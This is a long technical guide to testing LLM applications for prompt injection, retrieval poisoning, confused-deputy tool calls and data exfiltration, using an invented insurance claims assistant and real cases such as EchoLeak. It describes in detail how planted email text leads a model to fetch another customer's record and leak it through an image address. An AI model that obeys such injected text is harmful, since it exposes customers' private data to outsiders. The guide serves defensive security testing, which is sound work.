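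Testers start with a harmless marker. They mention it in one conversation, end the session, open a new one and ask an ordinary question. To prove that memory carried the marker across, they need both the saved entry and a later prompt that contains it. They then delete the entry and try again in another new session. If the marker still appears, it probably came from elsewhere, such as a search that found the original email again. A false alarm can also occur if the browser kept the old conversation open, so the session never ended. The testers replace the marker with an instruction only after they understand how it reached the new session.

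Memory can also carry data between claims without any attack text. Arceo and Narsing (2026) warn in *Securing the Agent* that a conversation may accumulate data without the application rechecking permissions. To test for this, a tester logs in as a handler and opens one customer's claim, then another customer's in the same conversation. If the first customer's marker is still in the prompt, the assistant has violated the insurer's second objective.

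### Three separate retrieval failures

When a retrieved document causes harm, the search may have failed to enforce the user's access rights, an attacker may have added content to the source, or the model may have followed instructions in the document. These faults can occur separately and need different fixes.

| Failure | Test | Evidence | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search ignores access rights | Run the same search as two test customers | The search log shows one customer's private record in the other's results | Both customers may read the document, as with general policy terms |
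| An attacker can add content | Send a harmless document from the attacker's own account | The document is in the index and appears in searches it should not affect | The testers loaded it with administrator rights |
| The model obeys what it retrieves | Swap an instruction in a retrieved passage for harmless text | The prompt log contains the passage, and the unwanted action depends on the instruction | The model makes the same mistake without the instruction |

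### When the search ignores access rights

Search ranks passages by how well they match a question, regardless of who may read them. OWASP recommends querying the index directly with different users' credentials and comparing the results with the permissions in the source system. This test doesn't involve the model, so variation in the model's output can't affect the result, and one record returned to a user without permission to read it proves the failure. The invented insurer adds a direct search login to its grey-box plan for this test.

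Some applications use one service account for all searches. The index then can't use the account to distinguish customers, so the application has to add a filter for the right customer to every request. Testers look for that filter in the search log, then try to send a request with another customer's customer number.

Arceo and Narsing measured the effect of a permission check in a study presented at an ACM conference in May 2026. They created three fictional tenants (groups that share one system) for finance, engineering and legal work, and put 100 documents from each into a shared index. In each of four configurations, they asked 300 questions from one tenant's account about another's documents. Without the check, 98 to 100% of the questions returned at least one passage that the account had no right to see, compared with none when the check was in place.

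The tests also included 90 prompt injections in each configuration. The unprotected search returned another tenant's data for 62 to 80% of the injections, while the protected search never did. Injection therefore gave the attacker no advantage over asking an ordinary question.

The leak rates should not be used as estimates for a real insurer, because the index was small and the questions asked for exactly the documents that were off limits. Both researchers work at Red Hat and tested a framework they had implemented themselves. Still, the explanation for the zero leak rate is convincing, because the model cannot reveal a record it never receives. The check also worked when the user's own software called the protected search, but a dishonest user could change that software to call an unprotected one. Testers should therefore send requests directly to the search service as well as through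 the website.

A search that finds almost nothing will also pass a leak test. In another of their experiments, Arceo and Narsing used a database that removes forbidden passages only after searching. The share of relevant passages among the first five results fell from 100% to 0.2% as the index grew from 100 passages to 50,000. Testers should confirm that each customer can still find their own records in an index of realistic size.

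Test results can also depend on where in the process testers look. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which searching first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's filter also ran after the search but leaked nothing, so the first study may have counted everything the search fetched, and the second only what remained after filtering. The testers log both. Only the text that remains can violate the insurer's objective about prompts, but a later check has to catch anything fetched unnecessarily.

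Permissions change, so testers also delete a test record or withdraw an account's access to it, then repeat the search. OWASP warns that an old copy may remain in the index or in a cache (a temporary store of recent results).

Email makes it less clear whose access rights should apply. One of the two main scenarios in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) is an assistant that drafts a user's replies to messages from many senders. If the invented assistant drafts a claims handler's reply to a garage, the handler may be allowed to see the customer's medical letter, but the garage is not. Testers therefore send messages from the garage's test mailbox and check which records the search uses for the reply.

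### When an attacker can add content

The invented insurer wants garages to send invoices, so letting a garage add a document is not a fault in itself. It becomes one if the invoice affects other customers' claims or the application treats it as the insurer's own note.

Research on poisoned documents often assumes that the attacker can add them. For example, *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add one document for each targeted question, and leaves open whether any particular application would allow this. The search software may not restrict access either. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a widely used search library, does not track who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding application has to control both. Testers prove access by sending the document from the garage's mailbox without administrator rights.

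Testers then check whether an ordinary question retrieves the planted document. A large index gives little protection against a document written to target a particular question. In the experiments for *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attackers added five false texts per targeted question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. *Safeguarding large language models*, a later survey, puts the success rate at 90%. The attackers knew the questions in advance, but a garage sending an invoice to an insurer could also guess roughly what the insurer will ask about it.

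Most applications split documents into short passages before indexing them, and *Confundo* (2026) points out that this can break up planted text and weaken a published attack. Testers who see little effect may therefore wrongly conclude that the application is safe. They should check the stored passages and, if the split separated the important sentences, try a shorter text.

A planted document can do harm even if the model follows no instruction in it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines how a document that resembles the question can push legitimate evidence out of the search results. For the claims assistant, testers compare the results with and without the planted invoice and note which genuine letters disappear.

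A document's author, date and source labels need a separate test. OWASP suggests forging them to see whether the application then treats the document as more trustworthy. The testers send the same text twice, once under the garage's name and once under a sender name that resembles the insurer's claims department. If the application files the second copy as internal correspondence, an attacker can pass off their own text as the insurer's.

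### When the model obeys what it retrieves

To isolate the model's response, testers put the same passage into the prompt in every run. They then replace the instruction in it with harmless text and change nothing else. If the unwanted tool request occurs repeatedly with the instruction and never without it, the model is probably following the instruction in the document. Testers then run the full chain, starting from the garage's email.

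The main false alarm is a wrong answer that seems to come from planted text but is the model's own mistake. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a paper on tracing bad answers to planted text, therefore treats the cause as something to establish for each incident. Testers should remove the suspect passage and run the same question several times before blaming it.

A false statement is different from an instruction. Suppose the garage's letter falsely claims that a handler has already agreed to a higher hourly rate, and the assistant repeats this in its summary. The assistant has used a retrieved document as evidence, as it is meant to. Training the model to ignore instructions in documents would not help, but checking the claim against the handler's own records would.

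### Kroll's test of an online pharmacy

Without logs, it can be hard to tell which of these failures occurred, even in a real case. Kroll's May 2026 article describes an online pharmacy whose assistant answers customers' questions about drugs. The assistant searches a large database of the fact sheets that accompany prescriptions and cites the sheets it used. A filter reads each prompt before it reaches the model and blocks suspected attacks. Kroll's testers got past the filter with a proprietary method, and the assistant then gave inaccurate information about drugs. Kroll warns of risks to users and of legal and reputational trouble for the pharmacy.

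Although the target was a retrieval system, the article demonstrates none of the three retrieval failures. The filter reads the prompt, which suggests that the testers typed their attack into the chat, and the search may have worked correctly. A log of the retrieved sheets would help show whether it did. If the correct sheet was in the prompt and the answer contradicted it, the model went wrong after retrieval. If the sheet itself was false, the pharmacy would need to find out who could change its database.

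The article also doesn't make clear how another customer would be harmed. Someone who types an injection into their own chat normally affects only the answers they receive. To mislead others, an attacker would need a way into their sessions, such as shared memory or a document that the assistant retrieves for them. Such an attack is plausible. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which is unrelated to Kroll's test, warns that instructions in a retrieved web page or clinical note can change a medical model's behaviour. But Kroll describes no such route at the pharmacy and gives no success rate. It also has a commercial interest in striking examples, having carried out more than 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025.

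## Testing tools, permissions and output handling by hand

The testers now know that text on an invoice can make the model in the fictional claims assistant request an approval. What happens next depends on the software that runs the tools, displays the summaries and sends the emails.

### Whose authority a tool call uses

Every tool call runs under an account, either the user's own or a service account shared by all users, and that account's rights determine what the call can do. To find out which account is used, testers log in as two people with different rights, trigger the same tool and check the account name in the log of the system that the tool calls. The application's own log is less reliable because it may record the user's name even when the call ran under the service account.

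The invented assistant's model can also request a record search, which the testers treat as a third tool. The database log shows that all searches run under one service account, which can read every customer's record. That is risky if nothing else checks whose record a search may return.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about this kind of mistake at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain the attack. The compiler also updated a billing file, which ordinary users had no right to change. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It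 could, so it overwrote the billing data.

The access check worked as designed, but it used the compiler's rights even though the user had chosen the file. The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, a user can give the compiler only a file that the user could already write to.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues explain that the model in an AI application can become a confused deputy, because it has legitimate access to tools while untrusted text influences how it uses them. For each parameter of a tool call, testers therefore ask who could have chosen it and whose rights the call uses. If a garage's email can supply the customer number for a search, and the search runs with the right to read every record, the sender can choose which customer's record the insurer's application reads.

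David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The insurer may never be able to stop its model from requesting the wrong record, but it can make the search software block the request.

David C also repeats a rule from a discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Testers can check this by comparing the tools available before and after the garage's email enters the prompt. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the assistant from summarising the email alongside the claim file, which the garage has no right to read. The insurer could avoid this problem by having a model without tools extract the date and amount from the email, and passing only those two values to the main assistant.

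### Checking parameters outside the model

The testers next send requests directly to the software that controls the tools, starting with one that should succeed. These results are invented:

| Request | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a claim that a handler has confirmed | Accepted | The tool works |
| Approve a claim without a confirmation | Refused | The tool looks for a confirmation |
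| Approve a claim using another claim's confirmation | Refused | The confirmation must match the claim |
| Send a free-text email that no handler has approved | Refused | The email tool enforces the approval |
| Search for a customer unrelated to the open claim | Record returned | The search does not check the customer number |

The invoice test left open whether an approval requested by the model would take effect. The model may make that request in three runs out of five, but the second and third rows show that the update tool refuses it every time, so the claim stays unapproved. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' terms, this is behavioural susceptibility rather than penetration. The last row records a serious flaw, which the testers found without using the model.

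The source code shows that the update tool withstands testing because it looks for the confirmation in the claims database. If it relied on a "confirmed" field in the request, the check would be worthless, because the model writes the request and could set that field itself.

The testers also ask whether the insurer's staff received an alert about the refusals. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. OWASP wants testers to verify that the assistant can't suppress or alter its logs while under attack.

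### What an approval shows

When other defences cannot limit the harm enough, Microsoft (2025) relies on the user's explicit consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Similarly, a handler at the invented insurer approves everything the assistant sends except standard acknowledgements, which it sends by itself.

Approval protects customers only if the handler sees what will happen. Testers compare the approval screen with the stored request and with the email that reaches the test mail server. A screen that shows the model's description of the email is a weak safeguard, because the text that caused a harmful request can also influence the description. Ordinary software should build the screen from the request's parameters, including the full recipient address and the destination of every link.

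Testers then try to change the email between approval and sending, and to use one approval twice. In separate advice to developers, Microsoft (2025) warned that a tool could change after a user had approved it and start doing things it never declared, such as sending data out. To test for this, testers can install a new version of a tool in the test environment and check whether the application asks for approval again.

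Even an accurate approval screen only helps if the reviewer reads it. OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording, confusion or approval fatigue can get a bad request past a reviewer. With the insurer's permission, the testers could put one wrong recipient among forty routine drafts. If the handler misses it, the testers know the mistake is possible, but they can't tell much about how often it happens from one handler on one afternoon.

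### When one tool's result affects the next

An injection can also arrive in data that a tool returns. In the invented claims database, a record includes repair notes written by garages. These notes enter the model's context just before the step where it can update a claim or draft an email. Testers try versions of the notes with and without an instruction, as they did for retrieved passages, and compare which tool the model requests next.

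Two tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous when combined. For example, if one reads private records and the other sends messages, the model can use them together to leak data. Testers look for every case in which the model can read something private and then do something an outsider can observe.

An outsider may be able to observe very little. Microsoft describes covert channels, in which an attacker learns one bit of information from whether the application called a tool. Suppose the garage receives an acknowledgement only when the model calls the email tool. A date of birth in the past century is one of about 36,500 dates, so 16 yes-or-no signals would be enough to identify it. But each signal depends on the injection working again, so testers with limited time should probably look for faster routes first.

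### Model text in browsers, databases, shells and emails

Developers who carefully check what a customer types into a form may trust text from their own model. But an attacker who influences the prompt can influence the output too. The consequence depends on where the text goes:

| Destination | What can go wrong | Harmless test | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | The page runs a script with the handler's access | A script that changes only the page title | Display special characters as plain text |
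| Database | Text becomes part of a command and reads or changes other data | A value containing a quotation mark | Parameterised queries and an account with few rights |
| Shell, which runs typed commands | Text starts a second command | A command that creates an empty test file | Run one fixed program and pass the text to it as data |
| Email | Text adds recipients or misleading links | A link to the testers' own server | Let software choose the recipients and remove active content |

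Testers need to find out whether an attacker can make the model write the harmful text and whether the destination handles that text safely. They can check the destination first by putting a test script directly into a stored summary and opening the page that displays it. If the script runs, the page has a flaw regardless of what the model writes. Testers then need an attack path that gets such text into a summary.

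Parameterised queries work when the model supplies a value, such as a surname, and the developer has written the rest of the query. Some applications let the model write the entire query so that staff can ask questions in plain language. Separating the values does not help there, because the query itself may be the harmful command. Using a database account that can read only the necessary records does help.

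Microsoft warns that an application that can run code may execute an attacker's commands with the user's privileges. Testers therefore run a harmless command and check which files and networks it can reach. Microsoft also points out that a phishing message sent through the application would pass the usual checks for forged senders, because it comes from the user's account.

To detect harmful effects, OWASP considers checks at the destination generally more effective than scanning the model's output.

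### Flaws that need no model

A customer may be able to read someone else's claim by changing the claim number in a web address. To test for this, the testers record a request from one test customer's browser and repeat it with another customer's login, then with no login.

Tool servers also need testing. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. OWASP notes that an MCP server may be open to SQL injection, to scripts that run in a user's browser, or to server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to request an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. To check for request forgery, testers give any tool that accepts web addresses the address of a harmless page on an internal test server. If the tool returns the page, an outsider may be able to use the tool to read internal systems.

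An attacker who can call a tool directly doesn't need to manipulate the model. If the invented update tool accepted requests from the internet without a login, no improvement to the system prompt would stop an attacker from calling it.

### Running up the computing bill

usd AG warns that crafted inputs can quickly exhaust a computing budget, raising costs or making the application unavailable. Long attachments are an obvious way to do this. Loops can be worse, for example when a damaged file makes a tool return an error and the model keeps trying again.

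The cost of a loop can grow much faster than the number of steps, because the model may process the whole conversation again each time. If every step adds *c* tokens, the total after *n* steps is:

total tokens = c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 110,000 tokens over 10 steps and 10.1 million over 100 steps. Ten times as many steps therefore cost about 92 times as much, although some providers charge less for text the model has recently processed.

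Testers can prove the weakness without spending the money. They lower the limit in the test copy to ten steps, send a task that needs more, and check whether software stops it. They also check whether retries count toward the limit and whether an attacker can avoid it by using several email addresses.

An attacker can exploit a spending limit. If all customers share one daily budget, an attacker who uses it up by nine in the morning shuts down the assistant for everyone. Separate limits for each claim and sender reduce that risk, with a limit on total spending as a last resort.

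### Data that leaves when a page opens

A web address can carry data as well as a location. When a page contains an image, the browser normally requests it without a click, and the server can log the full address. If an attacker gets a model to put private data in an image's address, displaying the answer sends that data to the server. Willison, who keeps a running list of such attacks, describes this as a common form of data theft from chatbots.

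A clickable link can carry data in the same way, but someone has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and put the results in a link, in characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the weakness that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

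Websites can limit automatic requests with a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. Testers should examine every address on the list, because a permitted service may forward requests to other addresses or let an attacker rent space on it.

Testers who watch only the browser can also miss data sent from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A crafted email made the tool collect data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. Because the request came from the provider's servers, it might leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's monitoring of its own computers. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, and the paper reports no evidence of a public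 campaign against victims.

Even a careful design can have gaps. Willison had admired how Claude's web-fetching tool prevents such leaks, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in that protection.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot weakness that let an attacker's email extract private data, combined several of these flaws. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse it from public material, without having reproduced the attack. Together they show which boundaries it crossed:

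| What happened | Boundary crossed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email entered the prompt | External mail to model | A filter for injections missed instructions that seemed to address the human recipient |
| The model selected private data | External text to internal data | Nothing stopped the email from directing Copilot's use of the employee's data |
| The answer contained that data in a web address | Model to web page | The link filter missed a less common link format |
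| The browser requested the address as an image | Web page to outside server | The content security policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that forwarded the request |

The attack needed no click, but the employee had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the prompt. The attackers could make that more likely by sending a long email covering many workplace topics, since Copilot's search could then match different parts of it to different questions.

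According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails or files retrieved for the conversation. He says his team knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented it.

The researchers built the path gradually. Their first version needed the employee to click a link. Replacing the link with an image removed the click, but the content security policy blocked the request. They then found a way through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the employee had to accept an invitation. Using Teams instead removed that requirement. Separate tests of the email filter, link filter and browser policy could have found individual gaps without showing that an outsider could combine them.

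Microsoft fixed the hosted service in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's vulnerability record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It places the flaw in a broad class in which software fails to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. The record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists no exploitation.

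Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. They disagreed about whether the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could alter data as well as read it.

The record doesn't describe the fix. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft now removes the link format and embedded images from external content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. They also list the defences they predict would stop each step. Their explanation of the list mentions "our tests", although they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

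Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which untrusted text directs a model to trusted data. Willison (2025) does not consider the pattern new and sees little need for a new term. This view seems right for testing purposes, since a team that already tests for confused deputies and images that leak data would look for the same path. The name is still useful because it draws attention to the second row of the table, where the model used internal data on an outsider's behalf.

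In June 2026, Microsoft published another record titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) and also attributed that flaw to command injection. The shared title is a reason to keep testing a product after a successful repair, though it doesn't prove that the attacks were alike.

### The complete path through the invented assistant

The testers at the invented insurer now combine their own results. They play a dishonest garage that has repaired cars for two test customers, Adams and Brook. The garage knows Brook's customer number from an old repair order and wants a private detail from Brook's record. The unique marker in that record stands in for the detail.

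The garage emails the insurer about Adams's claim, with an instruction about Brook hidden in the text. The insurer's filter lets the email through. Later, a handler opens Adams's claim and asks for a summary, so the application adds the email to the prompt. The model follows the instruction and requests Brook's record. The search runs under the shared service account and returns the record.

The model then writes a normal-looking summary of Adams's claim and includes an image whose web address contains Brook's marker. The application passes the image to the handler's browser. The browser requests it from the server that stands in for the attacker's, and the marker appears in that server's log.

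This violates two of the insurer's objectives. Brook's data entered a prompt about Adams's claim, and opening a summary made the browser contact an outside server. To show that the instruction was responsible, the testers replace it with harmless text and resend the email, and the model no longer requests Brook's record. The path works only in some runs, so they will need repeated trials to estimate how often.

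Several controls failed along the way:

| Control | What went wrong | Would a repair break this path for certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | It missed the instruction | No, the garage can reword it |
| Instruction in the system prompt to treat emails only as information | The model followed the email anyway | No, the model's response can vary |
| Permission check on the record search | The software accepted any customer number | Yes, if every search goes through the check |
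| Removal of outside images | The application kept the image | No, Brook's data would still enter the prompt and might leave another way |
| Content security policy | It allowed images from any address | No, for the same reason |

The repair that closes the flaw is in the search software, which should take the customer number from the claim that the handler has open and ignore any other number in the model's request. The search will then not return Brook's record, however the garage words its email and even if the model requests the record every time. The testers can confirm this by repeating the direct search request that exposed the flaw.

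The repair has to cover every route to customer records. The application must also start a new prompt when the handler switches claims, or Brook's data may still be in the old one. For some claims, such as a collision between two of the insurer's own customers, the handler will need both records. In those cases the handler, not the model, should link the second customer to the claim.

Adams is still at risk after this repair. Adams's medical letter may belong in the prompt, and the garage could use the same kind of image to obtain it. The insurer therefore needs to close the browser route as well. Handlers don't need pictures in their summaries, so the simplest solution is to stop displaying images there and have the content security policy block them too.

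## Turning a finding into a repeatable measurement

The garage's attack on the fictional claims assistant relies on two weaknesses. The record search returns any customer's record on request, and text in an email sometimes makes the model request a record and put the record's contents in an image address. One demonstration is enough to prove the search flaw, but testers need repeated trials to measure how often the model follows the email's text.

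The testers have already made the search software return Brook's record, so sending the same request another 500 times would add nothing. They would learn more by trying other routes to the same data, because developers may have added a check to one route and forgotten another.

Measuring an attack's success rate is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision. The insurer will repair the search whatever the rate is, but the repair will take three weeks, and the insurer has to decide whether handlers can keep using summaries until then. It might accept the risk if the attack works once in ten thousand attempts, but not if it works once in ten.

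### Stating the claim and the success criterion

The testers first write down exactly what they want to measure: when the garage's email is in Adams's claim file and a handler opens a new summary of that claim, the handler's browser sends Brook's marker to an outside server. This specifies the attacker's access, what the handler does and the harm, whereas "the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" is too vague to measure.

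The success criterion follows from the claim. A trial succeeds if Brook's marker appears in the log of the server standing in for the attacker's within five minutes of the handler opening the summary. The testers decide in advance how to treat awkward cases. An encoded marker counts, so the test software decodes common formats before searching the log. An image request without the marker doesn't count, but the testers record it separately because it still violates the objective about outside servers. They also note every trial in which Brook's record enters the prompt, since that alone violates the objective about customer data.

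IMDA describes a graded alternative to the attack success rate called the attack success value, which measures how closely the output matches the attacker's aim. It captures partial successes but needs a more precise definition of the aim. For the insurer, recording a yes or no at each stage of the path gives much of the same information and leaves less room for disagreement.

Some trials end without a usable result, for example because the provider's service times out. Counting these as failed attacks would make the assistant look safer than it is. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran 400 trials in which models attacked a deliberately vulnerable server. An earlier draft listed some results as safety refusals, but the full logs showed that the providers' services had failed. The insurer's testers therefore read the logs first, because an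 attack can also cause an error. They then rerun the trials that failed for technical reasons and report how many there were.

### Choosing the variants

The testers have time for 300 trials, so they test 12 variants of the email 25 times each. Using all 300 trials on one email would not show how other wordings perform, and trying 300 different emails once each would not show how reliable any of them is. As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but it also recommends starting with a small set to catch problems early.

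The choice of variants can matter more than their number. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) hid instructions in long documents such as code changes and email threads. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reviewed code changes that contained an instruction to approve them. It approved 34% of the changes when the instruction was plain and 87% when the text was presented as coming from someone in authority. A team that tried only the plain version would have badly underestimated the risk.

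Variants should include false statements as well as instructions. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 test cases in which an outsider tries to corrupt a task the assistant is already doing. In one case, a buyer disputes a purchase and the platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99. The buyer tries to raise this to $1,074.99 by submitting evidence, which can contain a demand for the higher amount, an invented policy, or a claim that the system can't process anything lower.

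Zhang and colleagues varied only the planted text within each case, keeping the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same. One defence, which detects and removes suspicious text, cut the success rate of direct demands to 2.4%, but false statements about the current situation still succeeded in 12.1% of runs. The insurer's email filter could have the same weakness, so four of the 12 variants describe Brook's record as part of Adams's claim, without giving any instruction.

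The testers finalize the list of variants before the first trial. If they dropped variants that seemed to be failing, the attack success rate would rise without any change in the assistant. If they change a variant in response to the results, it becomes an adaptive attack, and they count those trials separately.

### Resetting and recording each trial

The invented assistant saves its summaries in the claim file, so one trial can affect the next. If the first summary mentions Brook, the second trial starts with Brook's name already in Adams's file, and the attack may work more easily. If the assistant instead writes in an early summary that the garage's email looks suspicious, the attack may be less likely to work in later trials.

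Before each trial, the test software therefore restores the claim file and the search index from a saved copy, empties the caches and opens a new session. It also gives Brook's record a new marker of the same length. If trial 12 leaks the marker from trial 11, the reset didn't work.

The software runs the variants in random order. Otherwise, if the provider changed the model halfway through the night, the later variants might look better or worse for reasons unrelated to their wording.

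For each trial, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to record the model version, system prompt version, temperature or other sampling settings, retrieved content, tool permissions and final state of the system. The testers also save the complete output and the version of their own test software. If they later find a mistake in the success criterion, they can apply the corrected criterion to the old trials without paying to run them again.

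### Harmless control inputs

Sometimes the outcome an attacker wants also occurs without an attack. In the code review test by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B approved 13% of the changes that contained no attack. It approved 34% with the plain instruction, so the instruction's effect was closer to 21 percentage points than 34. In email summaries, the goal was to insert the attacker's link, which never happened without an attack, so the whole success rate was due to the injection.

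Allahbakhsh and colleagues start with a baseline run with no attack. The insurer's testers add two more controls: the harmless version of the email from the manual test, and an email in which a garage mentions both Adams and Brook for an ordinary reason, such as having mixed up two invoices. If the model sometimes requests Brook's record after the garage's email, some of its requests in the attack runs may also be a response to the mention of Brook rather than to the attacker's instructions. The missing permission check would be just as serious, but the insurer would learn that ordinary emails can also trigger the leak.

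A third control checks the measurement itself. The testers put an image whose address contains the marker directly into a stored summary, open the page and confirm that the test software counts a success. Without this check, a broken log would make all 300 attacks appear to have failed, even if some had succeeded.

The controls also show whether the assistant can still do its job. Zhang and colleagues scored every run once for the attack and once for the user's task. An assistant that refuses to summarise any claim would get a perfect security score but be useless to the handlers.

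### Four ways to judge success

| Method | Best use | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Marker in the output | Leaks of a known string | Misses paraphrases, and may count an attack that the assistant merely quotes |
| Check of the system's state | Actions, such as a changed claim or a sent email | Records a near miss as a plain failure |
| Human reader | Questions of meaning and disputed cases | Slow, and readers may disagree about partial successes |
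| Model as judge | Questions of meaning across thousands of answers | Makes errors whose frequency changes with the attack and the application |

Testers should use a marker or a state check wherever the objective allows it, because both need few resources and apply the same rule every time. The marker must not appear in the attack text, or a summary that quotes the email to warn the handler may count as a successful attack.

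State checks can be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes how AgentDojo, a widely used test suite for prompt injection, compares the final state of a simulated environment with the attacker's goal. If the goal is to forward all unread emails and the model misses one, or misspells the address, the attack counts as a failure. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also argues that such checks are too coarse and recommends that evaluations examine the whole sequence of actions.

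That is a good reason to keep the full record of each trial, but not to abandon the strict rule. An email sent to a misspelled address doesn't reach the attacker, but it does show that the attack got the model to send it, and a later attempt may succeed. Recording both the attempt and its result solves most of the problem.

Other questions can only be answered by reading the assistant's replies. Suppose the insurer does add an objective against false approvals in the chat. The assistant could word such an approval in so many ways that no marker or database entry would identify them all. The testers can read a few dozen replies themselves, ideally without knowing which variant produced each one, but for thousands they will probably want another language model to act as judge.

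The judge should answer a narrow question. Zhang and colleagues used code to extract the relevant field, such as the body of an email, and then asked a model one yes-or-no question about it. People who checked a sample agreed with 97.2% of the automatic scores, some of which needed no model. *LivePI* (2026) gave its judge the whole record of a run, so it had to tell the judge not to count an attack as successful just because the injected text appeared there. Showing the judge only the necessary field avoids this problem and reduces the chance that text in the record will manipulate the judge.

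### How a judge's errors distort the rate

A judge can be right most of the time and still give a very misleading rate. Suppose the invented assistant wrongly promises approval in 2% of 1,000 test conversations. The judge detects 90% of the real promises (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the other answers (its specificity).

There are 20 real promises, and the judge finds 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless answers. The testers therefore see 67 apparent successes, a rate of 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relationship:

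observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With these numbers, 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the rate at the start.

The same judge would underestimate a high success rate, because there would be more successes to miss and fewer failures to mistake for successes. Its two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of one third. A comparison between a weak defence and a strong one can therefore underestimate the attack's success rate against the weak defence and overestimate it against the strong one.

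In practice, nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled, and include the uncertainty from that sample in the confidence interval. They also recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then adding more examples of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

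When successes are rare, that usually means labelling more failures. In the example, the corrected rate would be 0.8% rather than 2% if the specificity were really 94%, and 3.1% if it were 96%. A judge that makes five mistakes on 100 failed attacks could easily have either specificity, so the corrected figure would look far more precise than it is.

The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. This number is small for a weak judge, and according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result then becomes unstable. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the testers would divide by 0.2, which would make any error in the observed rate five times larger.

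When successes are rare, it is often simpler to have a person read every flagged answer. Here, that person would confirm 18 of the 67 and reject the other 49. The measured rate would then be 1.8%, slightly too low because the judge missed two successes. Reading a random sample of the 933 unflagged answers would show whether the judge is missing many more.

### How reliable judges are in practice

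*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four judge models with 6,642 human labels. The labels cover answers from four open models that the researchers attacked with harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the judges performed, on average, only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after they corrected for the judges' false alarms. Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign that they were right, so adding more judges may not help.

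People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have been wasteful. The accuracy figures therefore apply to difficult answers and would probably be higher on a full set of trials.

Two studies of the HarmBench classifier illustrate how much the selection can matter. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judging methods, including this classifier, on two sets of answers with human labels. The classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of a set that included refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported accuracies as low as 45% for the same classifier. The studies also used different models and attacks, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but no single accuracy figure holds for this classifier in every setting.

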